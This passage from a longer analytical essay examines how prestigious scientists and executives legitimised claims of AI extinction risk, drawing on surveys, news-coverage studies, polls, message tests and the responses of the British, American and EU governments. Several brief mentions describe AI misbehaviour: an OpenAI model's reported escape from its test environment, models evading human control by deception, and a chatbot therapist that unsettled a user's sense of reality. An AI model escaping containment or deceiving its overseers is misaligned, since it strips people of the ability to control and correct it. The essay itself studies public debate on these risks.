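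Hinton's statements about extinction were much vaguer. In March, while he still worked for Google, CBS News asked him about the chances that AI could wipe out humanity. He replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. His more immediate fears were fake text and pictures, and "bad actors" who would misuse the technology. He proposed nothing as definite as a pause. His resignation therefore added little to what he had already said, but it brought his views to far more people.

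Part of the reason was Hinton's standing as an AI researcher. The Associated Press opened *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) by remarking that sounding alarms about AI had become a popular pastime among famous people, including Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger. It added that insiders' concerns were now "attracting particular attention". The roboticist Rodney Brooks had dismissed Hawking and Rees in 2017 because they did not work in AI, an objection nobody could make to Hinton. He had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, and his warning carried authority as insider testimony because he had worked on the systems in question.

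Hinton was also speaking against his own interests. Hawking had nothing to lose by warning about AI, and Musk soon had his own AI company to promote. Hinton told The New York Times that he regretted his life's work, and he gave up a prominent job at Google. People reasonably give more weight to an admission that goes against the speaker's interests, though Hinton gave up less by leaving at 75 than he would have at 35.

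For decades, Hinton kept working on neural networks while most AI researchers thought the technology would never amount to much. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman, an editor at The New Yorker, said Hinton was important because he had believed in the technology when nobody thought it would work, and had been right. That record also made his change of mind harder to dismiss than a warning from someone who had predicted disaster for twenty years.

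Hinton had been right about how to build learning machines, but that is a different subject from what such machines might do to humanity. LeCun, who had the same prize and a similar record of persistence, thought the danger negligible. Anyone who believes Hinton because of his credentials needs another reason to disbelieve LeCun. Hinton has since become more specific about the odds, telling the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance of extinction, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

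### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with more than 350 signatories: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton and Bengio headed the list, followed closely by Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the leading AI companies. TIME later reported more than 500 signatories.

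The extinction statement was newsworthy because people were warning about their own product. Roose noted that it was unusual for executives to say a technology posed grave risks while racing one another to build it. Two weeks earlier, Altman had asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry.

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, extinction had been a "taboo topic" and researchers who mentioned it feared for their careers. The organisers designed the statement to break this taboo. They wrote in the preamble that voicing concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns.

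In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose half the researchers in a laboratory worry about extinction, but each thinks the others would laugh. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as proof of being alone. A public list of names can make their worry common knowledge, which a private survey would not do unless everyone saw the results. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously spoken only in private. The organisers first showed it to a few eminent people, including Hinton, and it then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. An employee who signed below Hinton and the head of the company took much less risk than the first signatories.

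The extinction statement was so short because its signatories disagreed about almost everything else. Hendrycks told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list would dilute the message. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2023) explained that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. The earlier pause letter had paired its warning with a remedy, and much of the public argument was about whether a pause was possible or wise.

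The extinction statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already spend money on and nobody calls science fiction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks drew a lesson from each. The public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so he argued that a lack of public concern about AI did not mean it was too early to prepare. Countries had also successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so he argued that they could do the same for AI. The comparison also let the signatories indicate how seriously to take the danger without agreeing on a probability.

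The extinction statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war has an obvious weakness: pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed large numbers of people, and AI has never come close to causing extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) also asked whether the threat was as pressing as the war in Ukraine, which had made nuclear war an imminent danger, or as climate change, which the statement leaves out.

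The Center for AI Safety put professors and company heads in one list of signatories to the extinction statement, and labelled nearly everyone either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". It classed Amodei and Hassabis as AI scientists, and Altman and the musician Grimes as notable figures. In its press release, the centre boasted that the signatories included people who wrote the standard textbooks and the two most-cited computer scientists in the world. It did not explain why it listed them beside executives, but the mix makes the list harder to dismiss, because a critic can accuse an executive of advertising and a professor of being out of touch with the latest systems, and neither charge applies to everyone who signed.

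The two groups overlapped. Hinton had worked for Google until that month, and other professors are listed with two employers, such as New York University and Anthropic, or Princeton and Google DeepMind. Members of the older existential risk network also signed: Cambridge centre co-founders Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, Tegmark and Russell, and Dustin Moskovitz and Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation had funded much of the field. The number of senior AI researchers and executives willing to sign alongside them was new in 2023.

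### How much agreement fits in one sentence

Taken literally, the sentence commits a signatory to three beliefs: AI poses some risk of extinction, people can reduce it, and doing so should be a high priority. It gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% this century and wants more research grants can sign it, as can someone who puts it at 50% within ten years and wants a worldwide ban.

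At least one signatory did not believe that AI poses an extinction risk. Two days after the statement was published, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He explained that he had read the statement as a comparison, grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as risks worth taking seriously but not worth a panic, and had not paid enough attention to the word "extinction". The headlines surprised him, and he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

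In March, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut complained to Reuters about the pause letter, which cited her research. She had argued that existing AI could make nuclear war and climate change more dangerous without ever reaching human-level intelligence. She still signed the May statement. Her positions may be consistent, since an AI system that helps to start a nuclear war through bad advice would also be a "risk of extinction from AI". The statement's wording covers both that scenario and a machine that turns on its makers, which is probably what many newspaper readers imagined.

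Phillip Isola of MIT and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts also signed the extinction statement. When Struckman and Kupiec interviewed them about the pause letter that spring, Isola had said he worried most about countries using AI in war, and Barto had talked about propaganda and releasing products before anyone understood them. Neither view rules out a fear of extinction, but we can't tell from their signatures how strong that fear was.

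The extinction statement is weak evidence of how likely its signatories thought extinction was, but much better evidence of the legitimacy of AI extinction risk claims. Several hundred people with reputations to lose were willing to sign a statement that used the word "extinction", and most of them had no need to retract anything afterwards.

### Did the signatories speak for their field?

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, did not sign, nor did any of Meta's other leaders. He answered on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks because it did not exist yet. He wrote that it was too early to discuss how to make a machine as clever as a dog safe until somebody had a basic design for such a machine. Andrew Ng, who had made the remark about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, also dissented. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, Ng (2023)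 wrote that he respected some of the scientists who had signed but could not see how AI would cause extinction.

Famous dissenters are no more representative than famous signatories. A few hundred names are also a very small part of the field, since a team at University College London found more than 165,000 people who had recently written AI papers. Most of them were presumably never invited to sign, so their absence from the list doesn't show what they think.

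Surveys can do better. Grace and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned people in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, was a much smaller survey. The London team published its full results as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and RAI UK's article draws on the same answers. The three surveys seem to contradict one another:

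| Survey | Respondents | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | What is the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Half said 5% or more |
| Field | 111 | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
| Field | 111 | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% agreed |
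| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 (3,718 answered this question) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |

Much of the difference comes from the wording. Grace and colleagues asked for a probability, so everyone who answered had to give a number, even those who had hardly thought about the subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Researchers who share his objection may have been less likely to respond. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who gave 5% may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment.

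Small changes in the question's wording greatly affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% when the question was about AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the total. The figures suggest that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they are poor measurements of it.

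The two percentages in Field's survey add up to 120, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a researcher can believe that colleagues should think about catastrophe and also that the public discussion exaggerates it. Field's sample was small and included his own contacts and people from an AI safety fellowship, though academics outside AI safety also tended to agree that researchers should be concerned.

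O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the survey by Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They instead let people answer in their own words and sorted the answers by hand. This avoids suggesting extinction to anyone, but it measures which worry comes first, which is a much harder test. Even the most common worry, malicious use, got only 10.6%. Bias got 4.5%, but that does not mean 95% of AI researchers think bias is unimportant.

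The 3% also depends on how the team categorised the answers. RAI UK reports "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, they total about 10%, nearly as much as malicious use. That is an upper limit, because one answer could count in up to three categories and some people who mentioned control were probably not thinking of extinction. Even so, the share of researchers whose main worry is close to the extinction risk claim could be two or three times the published figure. That would still be a small minority, and it was about as small in industry as in universities.

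None of these teams asked researchers whether they would have signed the May 2023 statement. Field's first question comes closest, and the result suggests that the signatories were fairly typical in thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They would have been unusual if extinction was their greatest worry, but they could sign without holding that view. Signing did mean ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and no survey shows how many of their colleagues would have agreed with that.

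All three surveys also had low response rates. About 5% of those invited completed the London team's survey, about 10% completed Field's, and roughly one in seven completed Grace and colleagues'. The answers are also getting old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the London team finished its survey in the summer of 2024, before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Grace and colleagues collected their answers in 2023.

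## What studies of news coverage and opinion found

The warnings of 2023 made front pages, but that doesn't show how often readers came across the extinction risk claim over a whole year, or what they thought of it. Several teams have tried to measure the coverage, usually with software that sorts thousands of articles. None of their counts goes past October 2024, so they leave out coverage of the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 with a warning of extinction.

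### Robots and algorithms, 2015–2019

Crépel and Cardon (2022), in *Robots vs algorithmes*, collected 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms from 47 American and British newspapers. The yearly number grew by 163% between 2015 and 2019, while coverage of culture, the economy and technology in general stayed fairly level. To study criticism, Crépel and Cardon labelled 2,000 headlines by hand and trained software to find others that blamed a machine or a program for some harm. According to Crépel (2023), in *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA*, a talk about the project, this left 2,091 critical articles, or 7.1% of the total.

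They then mapped which terms occurred together in the critical articles. The map had two halves:

| | Robots | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Typical machines | Killer robots, self-driving cars, superintelligence | Facial recognition, search engines, chatbots |
| People affected | Humankind, workers, soldiers | Women, children, black defendants |
| Issues | Human extinction, arms races, job losses | Bias, surveillance, misinformation |
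| Harmful actions | Dominating, replacing, destroying | Filtering, censoring, discriminating |
| Time | Far future, far past or vague | Present, recent past or near future |
| Share of critical articles | 48% | 52% |

Crépel and Cardon call the half of the coverage about robots "prophecy" and the half about algorithms "critique". An English abstract of the work, *Criticism and Prophecy in media coverage of AI Controversies*, connects prophecy with fear, science fiction and religious concerns. These labels are themselves a form of boundary-work, since people expect evidence from a critic but not from a prophet. Crépel and Cardon also thought the criticism of algorithms was much closer to what machine learning could actually do. That judgment was reasonable for 2015 to 2019 but is now out of date, as the later escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment shows.

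The 48% includes criticism about self-driving cars, sex robots and lost jobs as well as extinction. Articles on the robot side made up about 3.4% of the whole collection. However, the software looked for criticism in headlines, so it would have missed an article that discussed extinction under a neutral headline.

Two terms linked to the open letters appear among the issues on the robot side: "petition" and "Future of Life", from the name of the institute that organised them. The English abstract of *Robots vs algorithms* (2022) calls a 2015 letter signed by Musk, Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky a milestone, and describes it as a warning of existential risks. But the letter those four signed was the one about autonomous weapons, which did not predict extinction. Newspapers had read the famous signatories' older fears into the letter, and the abstract makes the same mistake.

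For years, the press mixed up extinction risk from AI with autonomous weapons. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to June 2024 with a method that groups words by the words that appear near them. In the newspapers, the group they labelled "X-risk campaigns" had "doomsday", "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons" among its closest terms. In posts by verified Twitter users, the corresponding group had "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out", which are closer to Bostrom's argument. The method measures how closely words are associated, not how common either group was.

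### How Canadian newspapers cooled the argument

Few French articles about AI in the 2010s were critical. Crépel's talk also covers 45,608 of them, published from 2011 to 2020. Software classified 8,900 as promising benefits, 4,261 as critical and the rest as neutral.

Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *Freezing out*, tried to explain why very little of the argument about AI among researchers and policymakers reached the Canadian news. They interviewed English- and French-speaking journalists and used software to identify the topics in five major newspapers. They concluded that journalists, scientists, entrepreneurs and officials dealt with one another routinely, and that the stories that came out of these contacts promoted the country's AI industry, without anyone having to suppress the argument. They call this "freezing out", and the result a "cold controversy", a subject that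 people could be arguing about in public but mostly aren't.

Canada had unusual reasons to be proud of its AI research. In 2012 a Toronto group that included Geoffrey Hinton won the image-recognition contest that set off the boom in neural networks. In 2017 the federal government launched a national AI strategy, and it has committed more than $1 billion in public money, according to *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (2023). The article appeared on 20 April 2023, eleven days before Hinton announced that he had left Google. The prestige of Canadian AI scientists had helped keep criticism of AI out of the news for a decade, but in 2023 some of those scientists used it to get coverage for a warning about AI.

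This study covers one country, whose government had invested heavily in AI, and it doesn't show what the papers would have printed if critics had had better contacts. But it fits other findings about whom reporters quote. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) summarises earlier research on 30 years of American and British news, in which ten AI scholars got 70% of the media space given to such experts. Women made up 6% of the sample, and people from industry got more coverage than academics. The reporters were a small group too. Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a sample from four outlets, and later broke the news of Hinton's resignation in The New York Times. When so few people supply and write the stories, coverage can change a good deal if one of them changes their mind.

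### The rise in warnings after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They gathered 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian) and picked out the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. Software then labelled each sentence with "semantic frames", the types of situation that words bring to mind. The word "warn", for example, implies somebody who warns and something to warn about. Semantic frames are narrower than the frames Entman described.

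The share of warning frames tripled. Frames for quoted statements and leaders also became more common, which suggests reporters were relying more on experts, executives and politicians. In 18% of the warnings, the description of the speaker included "AI", as in "AI experts warn".

To see what the danger was, two people read 400 sentences that contained danger-related language, half from before the release and half from after. The table gives both readers' figures where they differ:

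| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a very broad or unspecified threat | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

Much of the increase came from mentions of specific misuses, such as email fraud and exam cheating. But references to unspecified "dangers of AI" also roughly doubled. A reader could take that phrase to mean extinction, unemployment or fake photographs. The pause letter, which covered several of these dangers, could have encouraged such references. The extinction statement is very unlikely to have done so, because it came out one day before the collection ends.

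The size of these changes is uncertain. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth. They report a tenfold rise in attention in their summary, but the monthly averages rose a little over sixfold. The mix of newsrooms also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before ChatGPT, and the Indian sites had published very little about AI until then, so some of the new alarm may come from outlets that had only just started covering the subject. Because ChatGPT's release, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation all fall in the second period, the comparison can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the famous people who warned about it.

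### A small share of a large subject

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest count of news coverage in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They started with 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and sort the effects into categories, with some articles falling into more than one.

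Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles. Societal risks, which include job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0%, nearly twice the figure for existential risk, and environmental damage in only 1.86%. Existential risk appeared in less than 3% of all 42,853 articles about AI.

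Even this count is generous, because the category also included war and the use of nuclear weapons after a loss of control. The researchers checked 1,060 of the model's sorting decisions against their own and found that about one in seven was plainly wrong. Their software also couldn't read many articles because they were behind paywalls, so the count represents free news sites better than the papers that ministers read.

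Extinction risk filled the front pages in the spring of 2023, but a few weeks of heavy coverage can still average out to 7% over the study's 148 weeks. As an invented example, imagine that newspapers published 100 articles about harm from AI each week, and that 60 of them mentioned extinction in six of the weeks but only five did in each of the others. Readers during those six weeks would have thought that journalists were writing about little else. Yet over the whole period, extinction would appear in 1,070 of 14,800 articles, or 7.2%.

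Coverage of the extinction claim is likely to rise and fall like this because news depends on new events. Job losses, deepfakes and lawsuits provide new cases every week. Extinction risk has no comparable events, so reporters need a statement from someone prominent enough to make it news. Famous signatories and resignations make the claim newsworthy, but only for a while. This explanation of how prestige affected coverage is plausible, but an average over nearly three years can't confirm it.

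Counting articles is also a crude measure of legitimacy, because a front-page interview with Hinton counts the same as a Terminator joke in a gadget review.

### Differences between countries and parties

Existential risk's share of coverage was largest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and smallest in Africa. The share varied about as much with outlets' politics as with region. Outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-wing mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets.

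*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period and compares American outlets by their politics. It groups extinction with lesser problems, such as a chatbot's mistakes, under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. Within that category, left-wing outlets wrote mostly about unreliable products, such as ChatGPT, whose "crude guardrails" people could easily get around, while right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and the loss of control over civilisation.

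The evidence for this contrast consists of examples, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets. Still, the contrast is consistent with the larger study. It is also a little surprising, because conservatives usually trust universities less than liberals do, so a claim that owed its standing mainly to professors might have done worse in conservative media. Musk's involvement may have helped, though nobody has tested that.

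Bias was a much more partisan subject. Left-wing outlets reported on software that had refused black people mortgages or wrongly identified them as criminals, while right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were "woke" and discriminated against conservatives. Allaham and colleagues found no such politicised language in coverage of AI safety. So as late as October 2024, an American politician could apparently bring up extinction without sounding partisan.

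### What people tell pollsters

People who see a claim in the news may ignore it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation, reviewed the polls in 2025 and found no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. In several polls since 2023, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and this figure hardly changed. Some other polls suggested that worry about AI in general was falling, and in several surveys people thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

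These answers are compatible, since someone can be concerned about a house fire and still think it unlikely. They also can't be used to determine whether the famous warnings affected opinion. A series that starts in 2023 has no reading from before the warnings, so it would look flat whether they had no effect or had their full effect at once.

When pollsters asked people to set priorities, however, they didn't rank AI high among the world's problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the reviewers work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships between people, which is about the same as the figures for loss of control. So when a pollster raises the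 subject, people seem about as willing to worry about losing control of AI as about losing work to it.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who had just read about Hinton would probably search for his name. The second is more telling, because a few families' stories prompted searches about regulation when hundreds of eminent signatures had not.

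Few people look up AI extinction risk, but this matters less for its legitimacy than the campaigners' disappointment suggests. Very few people look up pandemic treaties either, and ministers negotiate those without embarrassment. Prestige could have made extinction a respectable subject for officials while leaving most voters unmoved. Campaigners still need voters to care, because a government can safely neglect even a respectable subject if nobody votes on it.

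### The message test of October 2025

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested what would move people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed the messages to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. A message's score depends on how often people picked it as the most compelling and how often as the least.

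Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, children also scored very well, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics".

The method's main advantage is that people have to choose between messages, whereas many would rate everything highly if asked to score each one. But it produces only a ranking. Some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages were persuasive, and a person who found the extinction messages less compelling than one about children may still have believed them. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero,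 meaning that people chose the other two as best about as often as worst. Different extinction messages might also have done better.

The proposed explanations are less convincing than the result. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers that they can't connect with their own lives, but acknowledge having no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The first fits badly with their other findings, because the stories that led people to search Google were about teenagers who had died. They also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and attribute its effect on public opinion to memories of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, people pay little attention to the risk of extinction from AI mainly because it has no precedent, rather than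 because it reminds them of death.

The organisation wants to mobilise people, so it has good reason to care which message works best, and it honestly reported that the message about the danger it takes most seriously did worst. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run experiments on a separate question, whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms.

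### Does it matter who gives the warning?

None of these studies directly tested the effect of prestige by comparing people's responses to the same extinction warning attributed to a professor, a company employee or a celebrity. The existing evidence is indirect, so nobody can say how much of the public's concern is due to the standing of those who gave the warnings.

The closest attempt to test the effect of a speaker's prestige is a study of American and Dutch people, described in a forum post titled *Paper Summary*. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction and answered other questions before and after they watched or read an item about AI risk. The items included a video of Musk's warnings and a CNN clip with Hawking. Many participants became more aware of the danger, though they were no more likely to want the military involved in developing AI. The Hawking clip seems to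 have worked especially well, but the items differed in content, length and format as well as in speaker, so its effect may have come from a better script rather than from his reputation as a genius. People who answer the same question twice within a few minutes may also guess what the researchers hope to hear.

Some messages in the message test appealed to a consensus or to what other people thought, which is roughly how a signed statement works. For jobs and children, the two most successful themes, messages that simply described a risk did better than these appeals. However, the appeals named no Nobel laureates, and a reader unmoved by "experts agree" might still be persuaded by a laureate such as Hinton.

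Company heads may be poor messengers. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. The focus groups that heard warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were also divided. Employees who resign might be distrusted less, but no survey or experiment described here tested this.

The best-designed experiment is still the one by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta on AI and the environment, in which a scientist and a journalist moved opinion by almost the same amount. If the same were true of extinction risk, prestige would affect public opinion mainly by making editors more likely to run the story. But people may care much more about who is speaking when the claim is that AI could end the human race. Most already know that data centres use electricity, but they know much less that would help them judge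 a claim about extinction.

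## From 2023: how governments took up the warnings

Officials reacted to the warnings of 2023 much more visibly than the public did. Within six months, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission had quoted the extinction statement in speeches, and China and the United States had both signed a text about catastrophic harm from AI. These steps did not all carry the same weight. Official speech commits a politician to nothing further, putting the claim on the government's agenda means giving the subject a meeting, a staff or a budget, and binding policy requires people outside the government to act.

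### Downing Street in May and June

The British government promised to take seriously the long-term risk of a general AI whose aims conflict with people's in one sentence of its National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, well before ChatGPT. The strategy was mostly about economic growth. In March 2023 a white paper proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. In April ministers committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. All of this happened before Geoffrey Hinton left Google and before the extinction statement was published.

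On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three company heads may well have prompted the mention of existential threats. They were about to sign the extinction statement, but its signatures appeared six days later and so can't explain the government's wording.

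When the extinction statement came out on 30 May, Sunak reposted it and told broadcasters that he wanted worried people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", as STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. His response was still only verbal, and the next day Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government's approach as "keenly light touch".

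Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford went further in an interview, saying that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" within two years, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). The headline concerned weapons, which people would have to make and use, a different danger from machines that escape control.

On 7 June the UK government announced a summit on AI safety. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the experts' warning of the previous week in the third paragraph, directly after the announcement. This is the best documentary evidence that the signatures influenced a decision. But the summit had probably been in preparation for longer than the eight days since the warning, because Sunak was about to discuss it with President Biden. The press release also promoted Britain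 as a place to do business. It welcomed new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic, cited 50,000 jobs in the AI sector, and credited Brexit with letting the country act faster. The government would therefore have had reasons to host the summit even if it had no opinion about extinction.

Eleven days later Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce and took charge of spending its money. The funding predated the warnings, but Hogarth, an investor, had issued one himself in April, when he wrote in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described him as a leading authority on AI and cited his annual report on the field and his visiting professorship at University College London. He reported directly to the prime minister and agreed to sell his personal holdings in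 companies that built foundation models.

### Hearings in Washington

The US Senate took up the subject at about the same time. On 16 May Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee on technology, reminded Altman of his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, a more comfortable subject, and Altman answered about jobs rather than extinction. When another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that his industry would do significant harm to the world.

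In July the subcommittee heard Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most powerful models. Congress did not enact the proposal.

Some officials said they were paying attention because of the experts' standing. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and that the world must take their warnings seriously. His statement appears, with many from American politicians, on a website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, If Anyone Builds It, under the heading *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* One of those politicians said that as long as thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worried about the end of humanity, "I don't think we can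 afford to ignore that". The quotations show that politicians of both parties felt able to talk this way publicly, but campaigners chose them to show progress, so they aren't evidence of how common the attitude was.

The first binding American measure was an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that might evade human control by deception. Wang notes that the order also dealt with civil rights, jobs and biosecurity, so officials with very different ideas of safety could all support it. The order had legal force, but a later president could revoke it, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

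### From Strasbourg to Bletchley Park

Von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read out the whole extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, as an example of AI's "very real threats". She then asked members to finish the AI Act quickly. The Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring software and facial recognition, so the quotation added urgency to an existing plan. Her newer idea was an international scientific panel on AI, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

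Sunak (2023) quoted the same sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October. He put loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told listeners not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. His reason for acting anyway was that "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". He gave more weight to the worries of those selling the technology than to the authority of professors, either because those worries impressed him or because he expected them to impress his audience.

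He then declined to "rush to regulate", because he did not see how to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. He announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. The institute had public money and a written mandate that included loss of control over AI, but it could test a company's models only if the company agreed.

Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Their declaration does not mention extinction. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with housing, jobs, education and justice, and calls fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". It then turns to the most capable models, which it says might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It lists "unintended issues of control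 relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes, meaning that a machine might not do what people want.

The countries promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but the declaration bound none of them to a particular rule. Parties with very different opinions could sign it, as they could the mild open letter of January 2015. Signing therefore committed China to little, but its signature mattered for legitimacy, because a government that has signed a statement about catastrophic harm and problems of control can't easily dismiss the subject as science fiction afterwards.

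Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, spoke in London during the summit and asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked photographs: "is that not existential for her?" Wang reads the remark as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety. Harris still counted catastrophic risks among the dangers of AI, but argued that other harms should be included too.

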